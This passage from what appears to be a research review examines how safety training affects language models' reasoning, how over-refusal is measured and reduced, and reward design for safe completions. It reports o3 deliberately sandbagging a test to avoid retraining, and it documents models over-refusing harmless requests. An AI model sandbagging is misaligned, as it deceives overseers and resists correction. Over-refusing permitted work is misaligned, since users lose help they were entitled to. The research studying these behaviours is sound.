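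The same comparison on GPQA for two other reasoning models gave a less uniform picture. Each cell shows GPQA accuracy, then harmful score.

| Stage | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 58.6% / 60.4% | 55.6% / 50.7% | 49.5% / 29.5% |
| After short refusals | 35.4% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 34.9% / 1.2% |
| After reasoned refusals | 51.5% / 30.8% | 54.6% / 42.1% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

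LIMO is the odd case because it lost accuracy without becoming safer. Its accuracy fell by eight points after training on reasoned refusals, and its harmful score rose by one point, which is within chance. Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between reasoning and safety as seemingly unavoidable, but LIMO's loss looks more like damage from the training data than a result of that trade-off.

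### Why the reasoning models were unsafe to begin with

All three reasoning models were more harmful than the starting model, although their training was meant only to improve reasoning. The models with the highest GPQA scores were also the most harmful, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The baseline for the DeepSeek model is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues list the same instruction-trained Qwen as the starting point for all three models, but *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the base version of Qwen for the DeepSeek model. If *SafeChain* is right, the DeepSeek model never had the instruction-trained version's safety training to lose.

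Reasoning itself seems to contribute to unsafe answers. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. On questions about deception, the same weights had a safety score of 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. Jiang and colleagues forced DeepSeek's reasoning models to skip their reasoning by inserting an empty thought. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 50.5% to 99.7%. The model could therefore still produce safe answers, but failed to do so about half the time after a long chain of thought.

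Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found more evidence that the ability to recognize harm was there before refusal training. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on just ten examples from DirectRefusal, and its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful, but they can teach it to refuse. The fine-tuned model also refused too readily, declining about half of a set of harmless requests.

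### The conflict with SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues created SafeChain to make reasoning models safer without weakening them, and reported that it worked. They took 50,000 prompts, had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer each one five times, and kept only prompts for which a safety classifier approved all five answers. That left 40,000 examples. They fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek models on these examples and, separately, on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older model that does not write long chains of thought.

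| Model and training data | LiveCodeBench (coding) | MATH500 | AIME24 | HumanEval (coding) | Safe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 39.3% | 83.4% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 36.4% |
| 7B, SafeChain | 39.6% | 83.6% | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.4% |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 14.5% | 79.4% | 33.3% | 62.2% | 95.2% |
| 8B, before | 40.4% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| 8B, SafeChain | 40.5% | 83.2% | 43.3% | 54.9% | 62.3% |
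| 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 17.4% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 51.2% | 98.1% |

Some of the apparent gains probably come from errors in the starting scores. Jiang and colleagues took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, and measured the 8B model at 16.7% on AIME24 before safety training. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) averaged eight sampled answers per question and measured the same model at 47.5% before safety training and 41.7% after training on SafeChain. Jiang and colleagues measured the 7B model at 39.0% on HumanEval before safety training, while *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 89.6%. The flat scores on LiveCodeBench are therefore better evidence for Jiang and colleagues' claim than the rises elsewhere.

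The two studies also used SafeChain differently. Jiang and colleagues trained on all 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 were harmless requests with helpful answers. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 harmful requests, so they trained their model only on refusals for five epochs. Jiang and colleagues' models also came from the same DeepSeek family as the model that wrote the data. When Huang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on their SafeChain sample, it lost only one point on GPQA, or two questions, so the two studies' results nearly agree when the model and the data come from the same family.

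SafeChain's effect on safety is less impressive. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it left a 7B DeepSeek model's safety score at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49. The way Jiang and colleagues filtered the data may help explain this. Lee and colleagues point out that if a model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the prompt passes the filter with probability α⁵. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time therefore has a 3% chance of passing, so the filter removes most of the prompts that are hardest to answer safely.

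### How far the Safety Tax result reaches

AIME24 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The fall from 40% to 30% after training on reasoned refusals means the model got three fewer questions right, which could easily be chance. On the larger tests, the same model got 14 fewer of 198 questions right on GPQA and 21 fewer of 500 on MATH500. Without AIME24, the average loss was 5.6 points after reasoned refusals and 33 points after short ones. Chance cannot explain a 33-point loss, though it could account for some of the 5.6 points.

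All the models in the study had 32 billion parameters and came from one family. Lee and colleagues trained seven other models on DirectRefusal, and most lost much less. The 8B DeepSeek model dropped from 67.7% to 62.9% on four reasoning tests, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, dropped from 45.0% to 40.6%. Qwen3-8B rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, but that rise came entirely from GPQA, and its average on the other three tests hardly changed. Every kind of safety training they tried raised the model's GPQA score by at least seven points, so its starting score there was probably too low.

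However, Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This lowered reasoning scores less, but it also reduced harmful answers less. Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests in the HarmBench test, down from 35%, whereas Huang and colleagues had brought their harmful score down to about 1%. The small loss in reasoning scores is therefore weak evidence that more effective refusal training would also leave reasoning mostly intact.

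Huang and colleagues also did not train a control model on harmless questions with equally short thoughts and answers, so the loss might come from learning to refuse or from learning to stop thinking after six words. The GPT-3.5 data in the SafeChain experiment comes closest to such a test, because it used the same prompts as SafeChain, more than half of them harmless, but its answers had no long reasoning. Training on this data lowered the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5%. Answers in the wrong style can evidently lower scores sharply even when most of them are not refusals.

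### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues proposed that refusal training lowers reasoning scores because the safety data doesn't match the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights most where the model predicts poorly, and text written by a human or another model contains many tokens to which it assigns low probability. The larger weight changes can interfere with the model's other skills.

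To test this, they had the model rewrite the data before training on it, a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. It works in three steps:

1. The model receives the reasoning from a safety example and expresses it in its own words, then does the same for the final answer.
2. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or that comment on the rewriting task. The original text replaces any rejected rewrite.
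3. The team fine-tunes the model on the result, with the same settings as for the original data.

Two of the three safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, contain reasoning about safety. The third, DirectRefusal, has only a fixed short thought. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
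|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples removed about three-quarters of the reasoning loss and lowered safety by about three points. On s1.1-32B, the reasoning average was 68.4% before safety training, 47.0% after training on the original short refusals and 60.1% after training on rewritten ones. As Xie and colleagues added more of the original, mismatched examples, the 7B model's reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they held the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

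These results fit the mismatch explanation, but rewriting changes more than who wrote the text. A model that rephrases the same six-word thought hundreds of times is likely to produce longer and more varied thoughts. STAR-1 already contained full reasoning, and rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. The large gain on DirectRefusal may therefore come partly from restoring the model's tendency to reason before answering.

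The tests also cut off answers at 5,000 tokens, which lowers the scores of models that think at length. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the ordinary assistant model of the same size scored 57.4%. The cap cannot explain the accuracy lost after safety training, because it should have favoured models that had learned to think briefly, and those models still lost accuracy.

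Xie and colleagues' best result came from a memory-saving form of LoRA. After training on the rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful prompts, and its reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above where it started. Training the same way on the original data had no effect on safety, so the two runs are weak evidence about the value of rewriting. But in the first run, a reasoning model learned to refuse with no measurable loss in reasoning.

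### Letting the model write the data itself

A rewritten example still has another author's content. Lee and colleagues had the model write its safety data from scratch. Their argument starts from the KL divergence. Let p(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y, and α the total probability of all the answers that a safety filter accepts. Deleting the unsafe answers and rescaling the rest gives p⁺(y) = p(y)/α. For any distribution r that contains only accepted answers,

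KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ p⁺) − log α

because log p(y) equals log p⁺(y) plus log α. Only the first term on the right depends on r, and it is zero only when r is p⁺. So the safe training target closest to the model is the model's own set of answers with the unsafe ones removed. The formula for ideal RL reaches the same result in the limit where all safe answers earn the same reward and unsafe ones earn an unlimited penalty.

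A model that usually complies produces few refusals to train on. Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. They added nothing to harmless prompts. They then filtered the answers with a safety classifier and trained the model on the remaining answers, paired with the original prompts without the instruction. The instruction shifts the answers somewhat away from p⁺, and they derive a limit on the size of this shift.

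The prompts are the same as SafeChain's, which allows a direct comparison. The reasoning score is the average of four tests, and the harm score is the share of answers on HarmBench that are harmful.

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning, SafeChain data | Reasoning, own data | Harm before | Harm, SafeChain data | Harm, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% | 39.9% | 44.0% | 68.4% | 58.6% | 40.4% |
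| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 73.9% | 77.2% | 38.2% | 43.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 35.1% | 41.2% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 53.8% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 67.3% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7% | 64.1% | 67.6% | 52.3% | 44.5% | 27.1% |

With their own data, no model's reasoning score fell by more than one point, and every model became safer than it did with SafeChain. The models were still far from safe, especially the smaller ones.

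Swapping training data between two models isolates the effect of which model wrote the data better than this table does. Lee and colleagues generated data in the same way from Qwen3-1.7B and from DeepSeek's 1.5B model, which are about the same size, and trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning, compared with half a point when trained on its own data. Some of that loss must come from the mismatch between Qwen and the data, even if Qwen also learned to imitate a weaker reasoner, because it fell to about 42%, well below the 53.8% that DeepSeek's model scored.

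Scores also depend on whether the refusals include reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the model's own refusals but left it in the harmless answers, DeepSeek's 8B model fell from 67.6% to 64.1% on reasoning and became less safe. The model had written both versions of the refusals, so the loss came from the missing reasoning. Short refusals from another source both lack reasoning and differ from what the model would write itself, which helps to explain why DirectRefusal did so much harm.

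### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

RL avoids the mismatch because the model learns from answers it has just written. Jia and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the prompts from STAR-1. For RL, they used a general reward model to score the answers and a KL penalty to limit drift. The table shows the average of their four reasoning tests and the safety score on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions.

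| Training | DeepSeek 7B, reasoning | DeepSeek 7B, safety | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 0.37 | 67.7% | 0.73 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5% | 0.76 | 68.1% | 0.78 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.49 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 55.9% | 0.78 | 68.5% | 0.81 |

RL gave the best results in every column, though its lead over SFT on STAR-1 is small. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower either model's average score, although Jia and colleagues present SFT as harmful to reasoning. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same dataset, it lost 17 points. One likely reason for the difference is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. Xie and colleagues used 0.00005, as Huang and colleagues did, and Jia and colleagues used a tenth of that. Jia and colleagues also used large batches, so they made only about 20 updates in total.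 STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, so it also suited the DeepSeek model better. Some of the reported safety tax may result from weight updates that were too large or too many.

Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was about its next token after words such as "wait" and "hmm", where it reconsiders its approach. On maths problems, SFT reduced this uncertainty from 3.12 bits to 2.73, and RL only to 3.00. They take this as a sign that SFT narrows the search for solutions. The SFT model nevertheless did slightly better on those problems than the original model.

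Other results with RL are mixed. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model's reasoning average rose from 45.0% to 45.7%. GRPO also made the model safer, but less so than Lee and colleagues' own method, and it took 21 hours, compared with about three for theirs. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7B model with GRPO and a single reward for safe answers, and its average on five general tests fell from 65.5% to 61.8%. Learning from its own answers did not protect this model from interference between prompts.

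### Blocking the changes that damage skills

Instead of changing the data, a developer can alter the weight updates. Sun and colleagues do this with the gradient projection described earlier, which keeps safety updates away from directions that matter for general skills. They estimate those directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, from 100 to 200 examples per skill and refresh them during training. If g is the safety gradient, the update uses

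g̃ = g − Σ ⟨g, u_j⟩ u_j

The tests used ordinary assistant models, not reasoning models. The safety training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct includes the two older remedies, weight averaging and replaying general data.

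| Training | StrongReject (higher is safer) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 73.5% |
| Safety training | 95.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 72.1% |
| With weight averaging | 73.4% | 60.4% | 1.6% | 72.9% |
| With 10,000 general examples | 73.2% | 56.9% | 3.5% | 70.9% |
| With gradient projection | 97.1% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 70.6% |

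Averaging and replay recovered some skill but lost much of the safety. Projection kept the safety and recovered almost all the lost instruction following and factual recall, but MMLU scores fell further than without projection. The two protected directions represented helpfulness and truthfulness. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness during DPO, the SimpleQA score reached 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they protected truthfulness. Developers have to know in advance which skills to protect, and unprotected skills may still suffer.

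LoRA did not protect these models. After the same two stages of safety training, Qwen scored 29.4% on instruction following with LoRA and 51.9% when all the weights could change. Training fewer weights evidently does not ensure that the model's behaviour changes less.

SAVeR², the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues, combines several of these ideas for reasoning models. It starts with SFT on 100 safety prompts, with answers from a stronger model. RL follows, with separate rewards for recognising harm in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out, matching the answer to the reasoning, and being useful. The model trains on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks at the same time. Let g_s be the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient. When their inner product is negative, the safety update would harm reasoning, and the method corrects it:

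g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

When the inner product is zero or positive, the safety gradient does not change. So, to first order, the safety update never harms performance on the reasoning tasks in the training data. The remaining error grows with the square of the learning rate, which is another reason to keep it low.

| DeepSeek model | General average before | General average after | Safety average before | Safety average after |
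|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14B | 73.4% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

The averages barely changed, but the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the gradient correction it fell to 32.5%, and without the maths and coding data to 30.1%. The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of answers whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38% to 73%. SAVeR² keeps teaching reasoning during safety training, so new learning could have made up for losses that the averages don't show. The results are good evidence that developers can avoid most of the loss in capability, but they don't test whether developers can do so with training that only removes unwanted behaviour.

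### When removing behaviour leaves skills intact

Refusal training lowers reasoning scores by different amounts depending on who wrote the training data, even when the resulting models are about equally safe. After training on short refusals from an outside source, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and scored 18.5% on reasoning. After training on the same refusals in its own words, it gave safe answers 96.3% of the time and scored 48.7%. Refusing harmful requests is therefore compatible with good reasoning, and most of the loss in the Safety Tax study was probably a side effect of imitating unfamiliar text and abandoning the chain of thought. Removing a behaviour can leave skills nearly intact with one training method and badly damage them with another.

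It is harder to say whether the loss ever disappears completely. When Xie and colleagues trained all the weights, even rewritten data left losses of 8 to 16 points. Lee and colleagues reduced the loss to a point or less, but they used LoRA and included harmless prompts with the model's normal answers. Training on those answers gives the model practice at what it already does well, which accounts for some of the protection.

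Self-written data works only if the model can already produce the safe answer when asked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on knowledge from earlier safety training, which a base model may not have. Most assistant models can already write plain refusals. But when a safe answer takes a skill the model lacks, such as talking someone out of a harmful plan, the developer needs examples from a person or a stronger model. Those examples are the most likely to be unfamiliar to the model, so reasoning scores may fall most when safety training teaches it something new.

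## Whether a refusing model has lost a skill or is withholding it

A model's score can drop after safety training even if it has lost no skill, because it may refuse tasks it can still do, and some tests count refusals as wrong answers. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, gives refusals a score of zero. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of the 1,490 requests, so it could not have scored more than 92.9%, even if all its other answers were correct. If a skill is only withheld, anyone who gets past the refusal can still use it, whereas losing the skill would make it unavailable to attackers and ordinary users alike.

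### Three ways to fail a test

A model can fail because it cannot do the task, because it will not, or because it does the task badly on purpose (sandbagging). If it refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, a test that counts refusals as errors gives it a score of

S = (1 − r) · a

A model can score 40% by answering every question and getting 40% right, or by refusing half the questions and getting 80% of the rest right. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the accuracy on answered questions distinguishes these two cases, as long as the refused questions are about as hard as the others.

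The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show whether a model has lost a skill or is withholding it, because models write "I can't" in either case. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a full refusal as a statement that the model cannot answer, "in the sense of will not". Whether refusals depend on something unrelated to the task's difficulty is better evidence. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a safety filter on Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls on one task when a gamble came first in the list of options, and 1% when the safe option came first.

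Sandbagging is harder to spot because a deliberate error looks like an honest one. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published an example of sandbagging by its own o3. The test led o3 to believe that a high score would make it lose knowledge through further training. In its reasoning, o3 aimed for exactly 50% and chose which questions to get wrong. This reasoning revealed the sandbagging, but OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4's reasoning was often harder to interpret when it acted deceptively. Researchers can also ask similar questions with and without the threat. If accuracy rises without the threat, the model already had the skill.

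### Comparing a model before and after safety measures

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test every model with and without safety measures. Each possible cause of a poor score should produce a different pattern of results across the two tests.

| Explanation | Before safety measures | After safety measures | Further check |
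|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the skill | Wrong answers | Wrong answers or refusals | Still wrong in any format |
| Lost the skill | Right answers | Wrong answers | Still wrong with no reason to fail |
| Refuses to use it | Right answers | Refusals | Right when the question sounds harmless |
| Sandbags | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right when a high score carries no penalty |

Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training can't distinguish a lost skill from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, so a further check is needed. The model could also have sandbagged before the training, which would make a skill it has look like one it never had.

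There may also be no earlier checkpoint that is fully helpful and has had no safety training, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, as Anthropic did in the last stage of Constitutional AI. Bowen and colleagues write that the developer must then build a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation. The released model was not trained from this one, so any difference between the two includes whatever else the extra training changed.

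Outside researchers rarely have access to either kind of model, so Bowen and colleagues varied the form of the question instead. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test knowledge relevant to weapons but seem harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. They had GPT-4o turn these into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, was evidently withholding much of what it knew, since it got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right but complied with only 10–15% of the open-ended requests. GPT-4o had similar knowledge and complied with about half.

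They also retrained several open Llama models to comply, as stand-ins for versions without safety training.

| Model | Multiple choice, released | Multiple choice, retrained | Open-ended refusals, released | Open-ended refusals, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 22% | 23% | 74% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 54% | 52% | 80% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 64% | 64% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66% | 66% | 64% | 21% |

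Refusals fell sharply while multiple-choice scores hardly moved, as one would expect if safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The smallest model, however, refused 74% of the open-ended requests even though it scored about as well as guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions. It had almost no knowledge to withhold, so a refusal doesn't show that a model could have answered the request.

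Recognising a correct option is also easier than producing a full answer. On the open-ended questions, the retrained models mostly did no better than the released ones, even though they refused far less. That could mean they lacked the skill to use their knowledge, but Bowen and colleagues distrust those scores. The automatic grader sometimes marked more answers correct than was possible given a model's refusal rate, and with 39 questions, a single answer changes the score by 2.6 percentage points.

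### Refusing because the answer is uncertain

Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on factual questions without web search, and the models refused to answer up to 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more errors. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

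Refusal rates on SimpleQA's short questions varied by topic. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about 33% of history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% of music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they answered a music question, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. The models therefore refused most often where their knowledge was weakest, and they probably refused many of these questions because they didn't know the answer.

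Some refusals clearly do not come from a lack of knowledge. Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known YouTuber had married, which Opus 4 named correctly. Many other cases are less clear, because the model might have answered correctly if it had tried. On SimpleQA, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If the Claude models had declined specifically the questions they would get wrong, their ratio should have been better than o3's, unless they knew less to begin with. Settling this would require making them answer the questions they declined.

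OpenAI treats a refusal as better than a false answer, and notes that these tests are almost trivial for current models that can browse. The 70% figure is therefore evidence of caution about facts under artificial conditions, and should not be used to estimate how much usefulness a model loses by learning to refuse harmful requests.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal is the clearest case of a model withholding a skill, because the test questions are usually easy. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Llama 2 replied that this was a request for illegal drugs. They also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. A model that complied with everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts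 but fail on the unsafe ones.

The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without Meta's system prompt, full refusals dropped to 14%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model must have been able to answer many of the questions it had refused. When asked about video games, it mostly recognised that the setting was harmless but refused anyway.

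*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on XSTest and several harder sets in August 2026. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and FalseReject has 1,187. HarmBench, included for contrast, has 191 harmful requests. The table shows refusals written by the model itself.

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (higher is safer) |
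|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Models have nearly solved XSTest but not the newer test sets. They rank in nearly the same order on OR-Bench-Hard as on HarmBench, so models that refuse more harmful requests still tend to refuse more harmless ones. Opus 5 looks least safe on HarmBench only because Anthropic's safety classifier stopped another 34.6% of the prompts. The classifier also blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused.

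The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. A simpler method is to search for stock refusal phrases. Across all the prompts in the study, this would have put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33% instead of 21%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with such a phrase and then answers. It would have put Opus 5's rate at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because Opus 5 refuses in more conversational language.

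Average refusal rates can also hide much higher rates in one subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts in the benign tier. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, harmless or not. The benign tier has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and a classifier may account for some of the refusals. Even so, a biologist's experience of a model could be very different from what XSTest scores suggest.

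### How over-refusal arises in training

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that over-refusal can arise even when every training label is correct and no harmless prompt is paired with a refusal. They compared harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes inside Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states, the prompts form two separate groups at layer 13 of 32, but the groups increasingly overlap in deeper layers. The model seems to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and then make less use of the distinction, although overlap in a plot does not prove that the information is gone.

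The training signal has a related problem. Let m be the model's preference for refusing a harmless lookalike:

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Let ḡ be the average gradient of the model's error on harmful examples, which training pairs with refusals. Let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients for the lookalike when paired with a refusal and with a helpful answer. One small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes m by approximately

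η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

The change is positive if learning to refuse harmful prompts has more in common with learning to refuse the lookalike than with learning to answer it, as was the case in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals are also repetitive, so the gradients from different harmful examples point in similar directions and add up, while those from harmless examples vary more in direction. Each training step on a harmful example can therefore make the model more likely to refuse the lookalike, and correct examples of helpful answers have to counteract this.

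Chen and colleagues designed a training method, GOAL, to weaken this pull. It finds the ten directions that account for most of the harmful examples' gradients and removes them from the updates for lookalikes. It also trains the model to keep its internal states for harmful prompts separate from those for lookalikes. The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes. They compared GOAL with baselines that included plain SFT on the same kinds of data.

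| Model and training | OR-Bench-Hard answered | OKTest answered | Safety score, JailbreakBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | 26.5% | 76.0% | 96% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SFT | 66.0% | 92.3% | 96% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GOAL | 77.0% | 97.0% | 96% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-7B-it, before | 62.3% | 64.0% | 90% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-7B-it, SFT | 58.1% | 74.7% | 96% | 50.2% |
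| Gemma-7B-it, GOAL | 70.1% | 87.3% | 97% | 50.6% |

Some of the training prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, so OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, is the better test of whether the gains carry over to new prompts. Five hundred examples are very unlikely to have taught Llama 2 the answers to the prompts it used to refuse, and its MMLU score did not change, so it must have known most of those answers already. Plain SFT produced most of Llama 2's improvement, so the gradient correction was not essential for that model. Gemma answered fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts after plain SFT than before, even though the labels were correct, which fits the proposed mechanism better than Llama 2's result does. All three models in the study are old and have 7 or 13 billion parameters.

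Repeated wording in the refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They fine-tuned base models on 256 of these examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions. Trained on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained on the reasons alone, it answered 71%, and 80% when the reasons named the specific request.

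Leaving out the stock sentence made the model slightly less safe. Compliance with one set of harmful prompts stayed at 2%, but on another it rose from 2% to 6%. Average scores on general skills differed by less than a point. A stock sentence fits every harmful prompt equally well, so the model can learn to produce it in response to words like "blow up", even in a question about balloons. An explanation specific to one request, such as why counterfeiting money is illegal, would make no sense as a reply to that question.

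### From rewarding evasion to rewarding safe help

Reinforcement learning can teach evasion more directly, as it did in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. Suppose the reward depends only on harmlessness, with 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. If a careful, useful answer has a 10% chance of including something the reward model counts as harmful, it scores 0.9 on average, while a bare refusal scores 1. Training then favours the refusal even if the model can write the better answer.

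OpenAI changed this incentive with safe-completions, the method it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, which judges the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. OpenAI's o3, which had been through refusal training, fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. o3 had the knowledge in both cases, and its decision depended on the user's apparent intent.

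It starts with SFT on examples made as in deliberative alignment, by a reasoning model that can read the safety policy. For each prompt, that model has to choose one of three responses: a direct answer, a safe partial answer, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. RL then gives each answer a reward of

reward = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. With some invented scores for a risky request, the rewards might be as follows.

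| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Overview with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Safe overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. If they were added, full dangerous instructions would score 1.0, nearly as much as a bare refusal at 1.1. Multiplication also gives a bare refusal a low score, so the model has no incentive to evade when it can find a better response.

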